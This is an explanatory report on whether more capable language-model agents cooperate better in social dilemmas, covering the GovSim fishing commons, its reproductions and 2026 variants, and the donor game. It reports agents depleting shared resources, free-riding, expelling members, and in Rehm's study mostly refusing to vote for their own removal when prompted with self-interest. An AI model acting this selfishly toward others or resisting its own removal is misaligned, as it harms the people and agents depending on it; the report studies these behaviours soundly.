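# Do more capable language models cooperate better? Trends among AI agents and what they say about future systems

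## What is being compared: capability, cooperation and social dilemmas

Researchers study cooperation among AI agents by putting several of them in a game where each can gain at the others' expense, such as fishing from a shared lake, and recording how much each one takes or gives. Most current work uses large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and then produce text of their own. Researchers usually run the same game on several models, so they can also test whether stronger models cooperate more than weaker ones.

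Whether more capable models cooperate better affects how much effort should go specifically into improving cooperation. AI companies are already making their models more capable. If cooperation improved along with capability, future agents would avoid many damaging conflicts by default, and there would be less need for work aimed specifically at preventing them. If cooperation got worse as capability rose, that work would matter more. If the two were unrelated, making models more capable would leave the problem roughly as it is.

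Theory alone doesn't settle whether more capable agents cooperate better. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton calls a conflict costly if there was another outcome that every party would have preferred, and asks why very capable agents would ever end up in one. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI about as able as people across most tasks.) Such agents might be much better than humans at making binding promises, or at proving to each other what they are willing to fight for. But Clifton argues that this may not be enough to prevent costly conflict. Agents might be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can make their promises credible, and some might have what Clifton calls conflict-prone preferences, such as spite. Spite concerns what an agent wants, so more ability would not obviously remove it.

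### How a language model plays a game

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and uses the feedback to adapt. A language-model agent, on their account, is a model plus a "harness": ordinary computer code that writes the prompt (the text the model receives), processes the model's answer and keeps track of the state of the task.

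*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prints the prompts for its games in full. The prompt first describes a decision-making game with another player and gives the model the objective of maximising its total points. It then offers two actions and lists the points both players get for each of the four combinations. The actions have the neutral labels A0 and A1, and the words "cooperate" and "defect" do not appear. The model replies with a probability for each action, the harness draws an action from those probabilities, and both players get their points. If the game has more rounds, the harness includes the recent moves in the next prompt, because the model itself keeps no memory between calls.

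Other set-ups let agents talk more. In the fishing simulation from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), each agent privately submits its catch for the month. The simulation then makes all the catches public, and the agents discuss them in plain language before the next month begins.

Results also depend on which models play each other. In self-play, every player is a copy of the same model, so a model that tends to cooperate meets only partners with the same tendency. In cross-play, different models play each other, so a model's result depends partly on how the other models tend to behave.

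### Social dilemmas

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party does better by not cooperating, yet all do worse if nobody cooperates. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) has a shorter version: self-interest against the collective good. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, which has two players with two actions each. These are the points in the version that Tewolde and colleagues use, with the first player's points first in each cell:

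| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second player cooperates, the first player gets 3 points for defecting and 2 for cooperating. If the second player defects, the first player gets 1 point for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defecting is better by one point in both cases, which makes it a dominant action, meaning one that beats the alternative whatever the others do.

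A little algebra shows where the trouble comes from. Say that the first player cooperates with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*. Multiplying out the four cells, the first player can expect

1 + 2*q* − *p*

points. Its own cooperation costs it one point, and the other player's cooperation is worth two points to it. But it controls only *p*, so a player who wants points and nothing else sets *p* to zero. The second player faces the same sum and does the same.

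Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing its own choice alone. If both defect, a player who switches to cooperation falls from 1 point to 0. No other cell is an equilibrium. When both cooperate, either can go from 2 points to 3 by defecting, and when only one cooperates, that one can go from 0 to 1 by defecting. The only equilibrium therefore gives each player 1 point, although both would get 2 if they cooperated. Clifton describes this as a problem of commitment, since both players would gladly sign a binding contract to cooperate if one were available.

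So far we have assumed that the players meet only once. Suppose instead that after every round another one follows with probability *d*, and that each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. Cooperating throughout is worth 2/(1 − *d*) points on average. Defecting at once brings 3 points now and 1 in every later round, for an average total of 3 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation is at least as good whenever *d* is one half or more. So an agent that wants only its own points can have a selfish reason to cooperate, as long as it expects to meet the same partner again and the partner reciprocates. Game theorists call this direct reciprocity. It does not guarantee cooperation, because permanent mutual defection is still an equilibrium of the repeated game.

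The experiments mostly use relatives of the prisoner's dilemma with a different shape:

- In a commons, agents take from a shared stock that regrows, and to cooperate is to take less.
- In a public goods game, agents pay into a common pot, which grows by some factor before everyone gets an equal share, including those who paid nothing.
- In a donor game, one agent gives something up so that another gets more, and any return has to come later, often from a third agent that knows of the gift (indirect reciprocity).

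In Tewolde and colleagues' three-player public goods game, contributed points are multiplied by 1.5 and split equally among the players. Contributing a point therefore raises the group's total by half a point but leaves the contributor half a point worse off. Taking a share without contributing is called free-riding.

Cooperation is therefore measured differently in each game, such as by the tons of fish left in the water, a fraction of an endowment, or the size of a gift. A 60% cooperation rate in one game does not describe the same behavior as a 60% rate in another.

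### What a cooperation score mixes together

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this area, distinguishes a system's cooperative capabilities from its cooperative propensities. The corresponding terms in this report are competence and cooperative disposition. Competence is the ability to work out and carry out the actions that a cooperative outcome requires, and cooperative disposition is the tendency to choose those actions when able to. A model's score in a game depends on both, and on the goal that the experimenter wrote into the prompt.

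The fishing lake used by Piatti and colleagues illustrates the difference. It holds at most 100 tons of fish. Five agents fish it, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to that limit. If the lake starts full, the group can take 50 tons a month forever, or 10 tons per agent. In each of three groups invented here for illustration, every agent takes 20 tons.

In the first group, the agents divide 100 tons by 5, conclude that 20 tons is a fair share, and never work out that this leaves no fish to breed. In the second, each agent correctly calculates that the sustainable catch is 10 tons but takes 20 anyway, because it gives no weight to the lake or the other agents. In the third, the agents would normally hold back, but each is prompted to maximize its own catch and expects the others to follow the same instruction. All three groups produce the same data, with each agent catching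 20 tons and no fish left after one month.

More capability would probably save the first lake. There is no particular reason to expect it to save the second, where the fix would have to change what the agents tend to choose. The third is harder to predict. A more capable agent may pursue its own catch more effectively and deplete the fish, but as Piatti and colleagues point out, even a purely selfish agent has to leave some fish if it cares about its long-term catch. Rewriting the prompt could also save this lake.

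Greater competence can also lower the cooperation score. In the lake example, an agent that understands regrowth has a reason to take less. But in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that is told to maximise its points and understands the payoff table has a reason to defect. A confused agent that picks at random will look more cooperative than one that understands the game. The same improvement in reasoning could therefore raise cooperation in one experiment and lower it in another, even if the agent's disposition has not changed.

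The prompts give agents quite different goals from study to study. Tewolde and colleagues tell every agent to maximise its own points, because if an agent also valued the other player's points, the numbers in the table would no longer describe what it wants, and the game might not be a dilemma for it. Piatti and colleagues wrote their instructions to avoid priming either greed or cooperation. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, instruct the agents to cooperate and to maximise the whole group's revenue. Their task isn't a social dilemma in the strict sense, because an agent there helps by sending information and loses nothing by doing so, which means it has no selfish reason to refuse.

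The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* proposes evaluating the capabilities and propensities that underlie cooperative behaviour instead of measuring the behaviour directly. This would avoid relying on a single score.

### Measuring capability

Capability here means how well a model performs across general tasks, measured separately from the cooperation test. If researchers instead judged capability by performance in the fishing game, a finding that capable models fish sustainably would be true by definition.

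A benchmark index averages a model's results over many tests with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics, programming and factual knowledge. Chatbot Arena, the source that Yadav and colleagues use, provides human preference ratings. Visitors see two unnamed models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. The votes produce a rating on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their match-ups. Some studies use size, meaning the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or release date as the measure of capability, on the assumption that bigger or newer models are better.

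These measures usually rise together, but they can diverge in ways that matter. A small new model may beat a large old one on every test. Many developers don't publish the size of their models, so a comparison by size often has to leave out the strongest ones. Published sizes can also mislead. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models in *CoopEval*, has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them at each step. Preference ratings partly reward a pleasant manner, which does little to help an agent decide how many fish to leave in a shared stock. A benchmark index may include almost no tests of dealing with other agents. Tewolde and colleagues looked through the hundreds of benchmarks on popular leaderboards in April 2026 and found only two that involved several agents at once.

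Reasoning models make it even harder to choose a measure of capability. Developers train these models to produce a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, which usually helps with difficult problems. Some models let the user switch the chain on or off, and Tewolde and colleagues include Google's Gemini 3 Flash both with and without it. The two versions have the same size and release date, so neither measure can tell them apart.

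Training also affects cooperation. A language model first learns to predict text, and then goes through post-training, in which the developer uses example answers, ratings and rewards to shape how it follows instructions and behaves. This stage normally includes both reasoning training and training to be helpful, polite or fair. Post-training can therefore make two models differ in both capability and disposition. This makes it a possible confound, a factor that varies together with capability and could produce the difference in cooperation by itself.

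It therefore matters which models a study compares. A model family is a group of models from one developer with a shared lineage, such as successive versions or different sizes of one version. Piatti and colleagues, for example, test Meta's Llama-2 family at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Comparing models within a family keeps the developer and much of the training method fixed, so a difference in cooperation is somewhat easier to attribute to capability. However, developers may post-train the small and large versions differently, and with only three sizes, one odd result can distort the trend. Comparing across families gives many more models and a wider range of capability. But GPT-4o and Claude-3 Opus, which are also in the study, come from different companies with different data and different ideas of how an assistant should behave, and any of these differences could affect how much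 fish the agents catch.

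## Managing a shared resource: the GovSim experiments

The fishing lake in the last section comes from GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which Piatti and colleagues released in 2024 and tested on models from five developers. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment and built harder versions, so results now cover models from Llama-2 to several released in 2026. In the original runs, stronger models generally sustained the fish population for longer, though it is less clear which abilities explain this.

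### The rules and the arithmetic

As the last section described, five agents, all copies of one model, privately choose their catches each month. They then learn what everyone took and discuss it, and the remaining fish double. Each agent may request up to 100 tons. If the requests add up to more than the lake holds, the simulation hands out the fish one ton at a time to randomly chosen agents whose requests are not yet filled. A moderator, cast as the mayor, announces the catches in a group chat. After the discussion, each agent writes notes for planning its next catch.

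If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and nobody can catch anything more. Otherwise the run stops after twelve months. The agents fish before they first talk, so a group can empty the lake without any discussion.

Piatti and colleagues tell each fisherman that a ton of fish earns $1,000 and that the goal is to optimize income over many months. They also explain how the fish regrow, with a worked example.

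Let *S* be the stock at the start of a month and *H* the group's total catch. The next month's stock, *S*′, is 2(*S* − *H*), capped at 100. The stock holds steady when the group takes half of it, hence the limit of 10 tons each in a full lake. Suppose the group takes a fixed amount above 50 every month. Subtracting 2*H* from both sides gives

*S*′ − 2*H* = 2(*S* − 2*H*).

A monthly catch of *H* requires a stock of 2*H* to be sustainable, and by the equation, any shortfall from that level doubles every month. If each agent takes 12 tons, the group takes 60, which requires a stock of 120 tons. The lake starts 20 tons short of that, and is 40 tons short after one month and 80 tons short after two.

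| Catch per agent | Stock at start of month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tons | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Lasts indefinitely |
| 11 tons | 100 | 90 | 70 | 30 | Exhausted in month 4 |
| 12 tons | 100 | 80 | 40 | 0 | Exhausted in month 3 |
| 20 tons | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Exhausted in month 1 |

So one extra ton per agent is enough to ruin the lake within four months. Taking 10 tons each is safe only while the lake is full. If the stock drops to 80 tons, the sustainable catch drops to 8 tons each, and a group that still takes 10 tons each will keep shrinking the stock.

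The main measures are survival time, the number of months before collapse, and survival rate, the share of runs that reach month twelve. Agents that caught nothing would get a perfect score on both, so Piatti and colleagues also report the average total catch per agent, which can reach 120 tons, along with how equally the agents shared the catch and how often they overfished.

GovSim has two more versions with the same arithmetic but different stories. In one, shepherds graze their flocks on a common pasture, and in the other, factory owners pollute a shared river. Each model played each of the three versions five times, for fifteen runs per model.

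### The 2024 results

The models in this table are now old, and their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The table is still the widest GovSim comparison within model families.

| Family | Model | Survival rate | Average survival (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT | GPT-3.5 | 0% | 1.1 |
| | GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 |
| | GPT-4-turbo | 40% | 6.6 |
| | GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 |
| Anthropic Claude 3 | Haiku | 0% | 1.0 |
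| | Sonnet | 0% | 1.3 |
| | Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 |
| Alibaba Qwen | 72B | 0% | 1.8 |
| | 110B | 20% | 4.5 |
| Meta Llama-3 | 8B | 0% | 1.0 |
| | 70B | 0% | 1.0 |
| Mistral | 7B | 0% | 1.0 |
| | 8x7B | 0% | 1.1 |

Most of the weaker models emptied the resource in the first month, which gives a survival time of 1.0 and a catch of 20 tons per agent. The Claude 3, GPT and Qwen families all improve with size or version. The Llama-3 family doesn't, even though its larger model has almost nine times as many parameters as the smaller one, and all three sizes of Llama-2 also lasted one month. The 70-billion-parameter Llama models may have been somewhat better at the task, but survival time wouldn't show it, because a group that takes 100 tons and a group that takes 96 both collapse in the first month.

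The ranking of the best models rests on very few runs. GPT-4o survived eight of its fifteen, Claude 3 Opus seven and GPT-4-turbo six. Their results also varied widely by scenario. GPT-4-turbo survived all five runs on the lake but none on the pasture, where it lasted two months. Opus survived four of five on the pasture but collapsed in the first month of every run on the river. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the lake is easier because an agent has to track only fish, whereas the pasture involves both grass and sheep. That may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't account for Opus doing better on the pasture than on the lake. If these scores reflected one general ability to manage a commons, the ranking of the best models should not have changed this much between scenarios.

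GPT-4o also survived every run on the lake, so two models already had perfect survival scores in the fishing version in 2024. However, GPT-4o's agents caught only 71 tons each out of a possible 120, while GPT-4-turbo's caught 109. The survival score therefore counts some unnecessary caution as success.

### Why the weaker models failed

Piatti and colleagues think most of the models failed because they didn't predict how their catches would affect the resource over time. To test this, they gave each model 150 questions outside the game on each of four skills: understanding the rules, choosing a sustainable catch alone, calculating the sustainable limit when told that everyone takes the same amount, and calculating that limit when the model has to estimate what the others will take.

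Models that scored higher on any of the four skills also survived longer. Differences in accuracy account for 69% to 92% of the variation in survival time, depending on the skill. The figure is 82% for forming beliefs about others. The paper's introduction gives a correlation of 0.83 for that skill, which would account for only about 69% of the variation. The two figures don't quite match, but both are high.

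These correlations may not show much, because most of the models lasted only about one month. They mostly reflect the difference between the five models that did better and the rest, and a more capable model would probably score higher on all four tests anyway. The strongest predictor, choosing a sustainable catch alone, is also nearly the same task as the game.

The effect of communication is easier to interpret because Piatti and colleagues varied it directly. When they removed the group chat for the four models that had survived more than 10% of their runs, overuse of the resource rose by 22%. With the chat, the agents usually agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. About 54% of what they said was negotiation, 45% was sharing information, and only about 1% was excuses and punishment. Talking mattered partly because the models were poor at the task on their own. When asked to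 choose a catch in isolation, even the best model picked a sustainable one at most 30% of the time.

Finally, Piatti and colleagues tested the effect of universalization, the moral test of asking "what if everybody did that?", familiar from Kant. They added one sentence to each agent's memory explaining that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount, which they specified. Average survival rose by four months and the average catch by 29 tons, excluding two cases that already had the maximum survival time. In the lake scenario, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3 70B both went from collapsing in the first month to surviving all twelve months in every run.

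### The 2025 reproductions

Two groups repeated the experiment in 2025. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues ran eight of the original models on the lake three times each, and the same models passed and failed as before. They also tested DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, which survived every run and caught 119 of the possible 120 tons per agent. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, collapsed in the first month but got a perfect score when they added the universalization sentence.

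They then mixed models in one group. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent kept the fish stock from collapsing for all twelve months. In one conversation, a DeepSeek agent points out that the GPT-4o-mini agent has taken 20 tons and proposes 10 each, and the GPT-4o-mini agent agrees. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the stock lasted all twelve months in only one run in three, and with three it collapsed after the first month.

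With the same single weak partner, four GPT-4-turbo agents did much worse than the DeepSeek group, lasting 3.7 months on average, although GPT-4-turbo is perfect when it plays only copies of itself. One possible reason is that the agents had learned the right catch for a full lake, 10 tons each, and didn't lower it enough when the lake was no longer full. If one agent takes 20 tons and four take 10, the next month starts with 80 tons. If everyone then agrees to take 10 tons, the following two months start with 60 and 20 tons, and the lake is empty in month four. Curvo and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits the 3.7-month average well.

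van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, also largely reproduced the original results on model scale. They then tested reasoning-oriented models: Phi-4, DeepSeek-R1 and a distilled version of R1, meaning a smaller model trained on the larger one's outputs. These did better than general-purpose models of similar size, at a higher computing cost. The comparison is useful because it holds size roughly constant, so the advantage can't simply come from having more parameters. It also goes the opposite way from the public goods experiments discussed below, where reasoning models contributed less. One likely cause is the goal that GovSim gives its agents. An agent that reasons carefully about its long-run income in this game finds a reason to hold back.

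### Competence or disposition?

The universalization result looks like good evidence that the weaker models lacked competence. The added sentence mostly gives the agents a number they had failed to work out, and many of them then used it. It doesn't ask them to be kind or to care about the lake. Similarly, van Erven and colleagues found that older models benefited a lot from an explicit limit, whereas newer ones coped better when the limit was only implied.

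But the sentence also gives all five agents the same figure to settle on, and it invites each of them to think about its choice as a rule for everyone, which might affect what they are inclined to do. Knowing the number also wasn't always enough. Even with the sentence, Llama-3 70B destroyed the pasture in the first month. On the lake, Haiku survived twelve months with the sentence, while the larger Sonnet averaged 6.6. Sonnet's runs varied widely, so I would treat this as weak evidence, but we wouldn't expect this result if a missing calculation were the only thing holding both models back.

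Curvo and colleagues report a result that is harder to reconcile with the competence explanation. In their version of the game, five agents share a house and have to remove accumulating trash, which requires some personal sacrifice. The researchers say this version is mathematically equivalent to the lake. Of eleven models that played both, three survived every run on the lake and eight survived every run in the house. Llama-2 13B, which ruined the lake immediately, kept the house livable for the full twelve months.

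It seems unlikely that Llama-2 13B can do the arithmetic for trash but not for fish. Curvo and colleagues mention loss aversion as one explanation. They also observed that agents in the house talked about taking turns, which agents at the lake never did. People often share chores by rota, and the models may have learned this pattern from their training text. If so, a weak model can get a good score without understanding the dynamics, as long as its habitual response to the story happens to be sustainable. That behaviour is neither competence in the sense used here nor a general cooperative disposition, since it disappears when the story changes.

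Instructions also affect cooperation, even when the model stays the same. In one of the original experiments, four GPT-4o agents fished for three months, and then Piatti and colleagues added a fifth that was told to make money and not care whether any fish remained. The survival rate across the three stories fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average total catch roughly halved, from 66 tons to 35. The lake still survived every time, and all the losses came on the pasture and the river. In one example run, the newcomer took a large catch at first and then cut back after the others talked to it. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the four original agents also got a new line about caring for their village, but the newcomer was the same model as the others with different instructions.

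Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, found that smaller changes to the prompt can also have an effect. They told the agents how they related to each other, such as whether they trusted one another, without changing the rules. In groups of three, fully positive relations gave clearly better sustainability than fully negative ones in 10 of 12 combinations of model and relation. Telling the agents that their relations were neutral gave worse results than saying nothing in 11 of 12 cases. The effect also depended on the model. In groups of five, positive relations helped Llama-3.3 70B substantially in several set-ups, while GPT-4.1 stayed close to its usual score.

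I think the 2024 trend mostly reflects competence. Stronger models were better at recognizing that restraint would serve the goal in their prompt and at agreeing on a limit. GovSim doesn't show whether they would be as restrained if restraint reduced their long-run income, because its agents never clearly face that choice.

### Harder versions in 2026

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, added hunger to the lake. Each of the five agents now needs 7 tons per round, or 35 tons for the group. An agent that falls short has to use its savings, and if these run out it starves and leaves the game for good. There are three levels of difficulty:

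- In the standard game the lake can hold 100 tons throughout, so it yields up to 50 tons a round.
- In the "duress" game its capacity shrinks to 65 tons. The early plenty makes up for the later shortage, but there is nothing to spare.
- In the "fatal" game capacity shrinks to 56 tons, which yields 28 tons a round. That feeds four agents, so all five can survive only with resources stored outside the lake.

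Rehm ran each game with and without self-government. Under self-government, the agents write laws as short computer programs, vote on them and follow the ones that pass. His main score is the percentage of runs that last all twelve rounds without anyone starving. A run can still succeed if the group expels some of its members, because expulsion doesn't count as starvation. A weaker score only requires that one agent is left at the end. The table gives the main score, with each percentage based on five runs.

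| Model | Standard, no laws | Standard, with laws | Duress, with laws | Fatal, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 60% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 60% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
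| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Five of the eight models, including the small GPT-5.4 Nano, get a perfect score in the standard game when they can make laws. Together with the perfect scores from 2024 and 2025, this suggests that the easy commons game is nearly saturated, meaning that good models reach the maximum score and can no longer be distinguished. This makes the game less useful for testing still stronger models. Without laws, though, only GPT-5.4 Mini succeeds every time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 overfishes in every round and collapses after 2.6 rounds on average. The overall gain from law-making, from 52.5% to 75%, isn't statistically significant once Rehm corrects for running several tests.

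Mistral Large 3 fails in an unusual way. Without laws, it never overfishes the standard lake and every run reaches round twelve, so it gets 100% on the weaker score. But on average only 1.6 of the five agents are still alive by then. The others starved even though the lake could have fed all five. Judged on restraint alone, this model would have ranked at the top. Mistral Small 4 succeeds in 60% of runs under the same conditions, so the smaller Mistral model does better here.

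In the fatal game only one run in forty succeeds. The agents write many laws to expel members but almost always vote them down. When Rehm switched on extended reasoning, successes rose to eleven in forty. This is doubtful evidence that more capable agents cooperate better, because all eleven successes involved removing members. In the runs that reached the end, only about two agents were left on average, although the lake could feed four. Reasoning also didn't help every model. It raised the success rate of both GPT-5.4 models from 0% to 60%, but Qwen 3.5 Flash went from lasting 10.4 rounds to 2.8. Giving the group a starting reserve of 100 units also produced eleven successes, and in ten of these all five agents survived.

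Rehm also asked the models to vote on a fixed law that would remove the model casting the vote. Under fatal scarcity, they accepted their own removal 91% of the time when given a sentence about duty to the community, but only 2.5% of the time when given one about self-interest. The models' abilities were the same in both cases, so a cooperation score from this game depends heavily on wording unrelated to capability.

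*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) instead removes the conversation between agents. Four copies of a model play households that produce electricity by day, need it at night and share an energy reserve. Each household's goal is to keep its own supply running. The agents also can't see what the others have taken, but the prompt warns them that heavy use can reduce everyone's future capacity.

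The reserve regrows by *rS*(1 − *S*/*K*) per round, where *S* is its current level, *K* its capacity and *r* the speed of regrowth. Regrowth peaks at *rK*/4, when the reserve is half full. In the scarcest condition, this peak is 9.17 kilowatt-hours per round, while the four households together want 11 from the reserve. They could close the gap if each cut about half a kilowatt-hour from its nightly demand of 10. The reserve starts at half capacity, and if nobody cuts back or contributes, it can no longer meet demand by the tenth round, even ignoring wear on the storage.

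Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, with ten runs per condition. All three models preserved the reserve, or very nearly did, when regrowth could cover demand, but ran it down when regrowth could not. In the scarcest condition, the reserve averaged 39% below its most productive level for GPT-5.4-mini, 46% below for Gemini and 58% below for Grok.

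To check whether this was avoidable, they calculated what purely self-interested households would do under the same rules. Such households preserve the reserve if they value each round at 95% of the one before, but at 90% they drain it about as badly as the models did. So selfishness alone doesn't explain the result. The agents acted as if they gave too little weight to later rounds, which is close to what Piatti and colleagues had concluded about much weaker models two years earlier. An agent that can't talk to the others may also draw more because it expects them to do the same. The study has only one model from each developer, so we can't tell from the order among the three whether ability or training made the difference.

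## Giving on the strength of reputation: the donor game

In GovSim, an agent that takes fewer fish can benefit because it will fish the same lake next month. In a donor game, a donor can benefit from giving only through reputation, a mechanism called indirect reciprocity. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested whether groups of language-model agents could develop indirect reciprocity over ten generations. Groups of Claude agents did so in most runs, while groups of GPT-4o agents gave less and less.

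### When giving pays

Suppose people take turns as donor and recipient, with a new partner each time. A donor can give up an amount *c* so that the recipient gains a larger amount *b*. Suppose also that everyone else gives unless they know the recipient has refused to give before. Let *q* be the probability that your next donor knows what you did.

If you give, you pay *c* and later receive *b*. If you refuse, you save *c*, but you receive *b* only if the next donor hasn't found out, which is worth (1 − *q*)*b* on average. Giving therefore raises what you can expect to receive by *qb*, and it pays when

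*qb* > *c*.

With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, you gain by giving if the probability *q* that the next donor knows your record is more than half. At *q* = 0.8, giving up 1 unit brings back 1.6 on average. At *q* = 0.4, it brings back only 0.8, so a selfish donor would refuse.

Vallinder and Hughes take this condition from a 1998 model by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, in which each person has an image score that rises when they give and falls when they refuse. Donors who follow the image-scoring strategy give only to people whose score is high enough.

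People who give to everyone can undermine image scoring. As long as nobody free-rides, these unconditional givers do as well as the donors who check scores, so nothing stops them from becoming more common. If they make up a share *u* of the population, a free-rider gets caught and refused with probability (1 − *u*)*q* instead of *q*. With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, free-riders do better than givers once more than half the population gives unconditionally, even if everyone's record is always known. Game theorists call the unconditional givers second-order free-riders, because they benefit when others refuse to help free-riders but never refuse anyone themselves.

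Under image scoring, refusing to give also hurts the donor's own reputation. A donor who turns down a known free-rider saves *c* but loses an expected *qb* because their image score falls. So whenever giving benefits the donor (*qb* > *c*), punishing a free-rider by refusing leaves the donor worse off.

Later models solve this by judging a refusal according to who was refused. Vallinder and Hughes cite work showing that, if every reputation is either good or bad, eight norms can keep cooperation stable. Under all eight, donors should refuse recipients with a bad reputation, and a good donor who does so stays good. This is called justified punishment. To apply it, an observer needs to know both what the donor did and what the recipient had done before.

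### Ten generations of donors

Each generation in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment has twelve agents, all running on the same model. It goes as follows:

1. Each agent reads the rules and writes a one-sentence strategy. Its stated goal is to have as many units as possible at the end, and the prompt adds that the best-performing half will survive.
2. Every agent starts with 10 units. In each of twelve rounds the agents form pairs, the donor gives up as much as it likes, and the recipient gets double that amount. Donors and recipients swap roles every round.
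3. Before deciding, the donor sees what share of its resources the recipient gave in the previous round, what that recipient's partner had given the round before, and so on, up to three rounds back.
4. The six agents with the most units survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and modify them to write their own.

The process runs for ten generations, and the researchers repeated it five times for each model. They describe it as an idealized picture of users replacing agents that do worse than others. Receiving in the final round is an advantage, so each generation plays the game twice to give every agent one turn as a final-round recipient.

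Vallinder and Hughes say that no two agents meet twice, which would rule out direct reciprocity. This can't be strictly true, because each agent has only eleven possible partners for twelve rounds. But donors see only the recipient's latest gift, so they have little chance to repay old favors anyway.

Because donations double, small differences in generosity grow into large differences in final resources. The table gives the average result, calculated from the game's rules, if every agent always donates the same share of its resources.

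| Share donated every time | Average units after 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 10% | 19 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 75% | 3,483 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

Vallinder and Hughes report final resources in charts. When they discussed the results on the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, the host put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at roughly 3,000 to 5,000 units, Gemini 1.5 Flash at a few hundred and GPT-4o at close to zero. GPT-4o's average can't be below 10, because donations only add to the total. By these estimates, Claude's score is about ten times Gemini's, but according to the table above, a group could make up that difference by donating about 75% instead of 50%.

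Claude was also the only model whose average rose over the generations. Gemini's changed little overall, though several of its runs improved and then fell sharply. GPT-4o declined slightly in all five runs. In each model's best run, the average share donated rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o.

Even Claude's agents developed cooperation in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation had donated 50%, 53% and 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that groups may end up in mutual defection if their initial generosity is below some threshold. That is plausible, but with only five runs, the two least generous groups would be the two failures one time in ten by chance alone. If the threshold is real, random differences in what the agents write at the start can determine whether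 groups of the same model end up cooperating.

### What the agents inherited

Vallinder and Hughes print example strategies from the first and last generations, summarized here.

| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Start at 40%, then give the average of the visible donations, between 10% and 70% | Start at 62%, then give a weighted average of the visible donations plus 19 points, between 28% and 89%, with a separate formula for recipients that gave under 24% |
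| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Start with a "moderate" donation and adjust to how the recipient and its partner behaved | Much the same, with less weight on the partner and some forgiveness |
| GPT-4o | Start at 20%, then add 10 points if the recipient gave over half and subtract 10 if it gave less, with a minimum of 10% | Start at 6%, add 7 points if anyone visible gave over half, subtract 4 if anyone gave under a quarter, and stay between 6% and 42% |

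If every agent followed the late Claude strategy, donations would rise to the 89% limit within a few rounds, because each donor adds 19 points to what it sees others giving. Donations wouldn't rise this way if every agent followed the late GPT-4o strategy, because it increases a donation only after someone has given more than half, and its own upper limit is 42%.

The Claude strategy also discourages free-riding, since a recipient that gave nothing gets only about a quarter of the donor's resources. But it makes no exception for justified punishment. Suppose a recipient gave 30% to its last partner, and the third visible donation was 50%. The strategy gives the recipient about 60% if that partner had given 80%, but only about 46% if the partner had given 10%. An agent that held back from a stingy partner therefore gets less than one that held back from a generous partner, which is the reverse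 of what the stable norms require.

This was one example, but Hughes described a similar result on the podcast. In preliminary tests, Claude seemed to punish agents equally for refusing to give, whether or not the recipient was a defector. When Vallinder and Hughes showed donors only the latest donation, cooperation among Claude agents grew less. The additional history may have helped mainly by showing how much others were giving in general.

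Newer models may have the same limitation. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged actions in a three-player game whose two choices had neutral labels. When given only basic information about the game and the players' reputations, both models tended to approve of cooperation and disapprove of defection regardless of whom the action affected, much as image scoring does.

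The extra rules in late strategies are not always improvements. The full Claude strategy includes a rule to raise donations in the final 14% of rounds, but the rule never takes effect because the agents don't know how many rounds there are.

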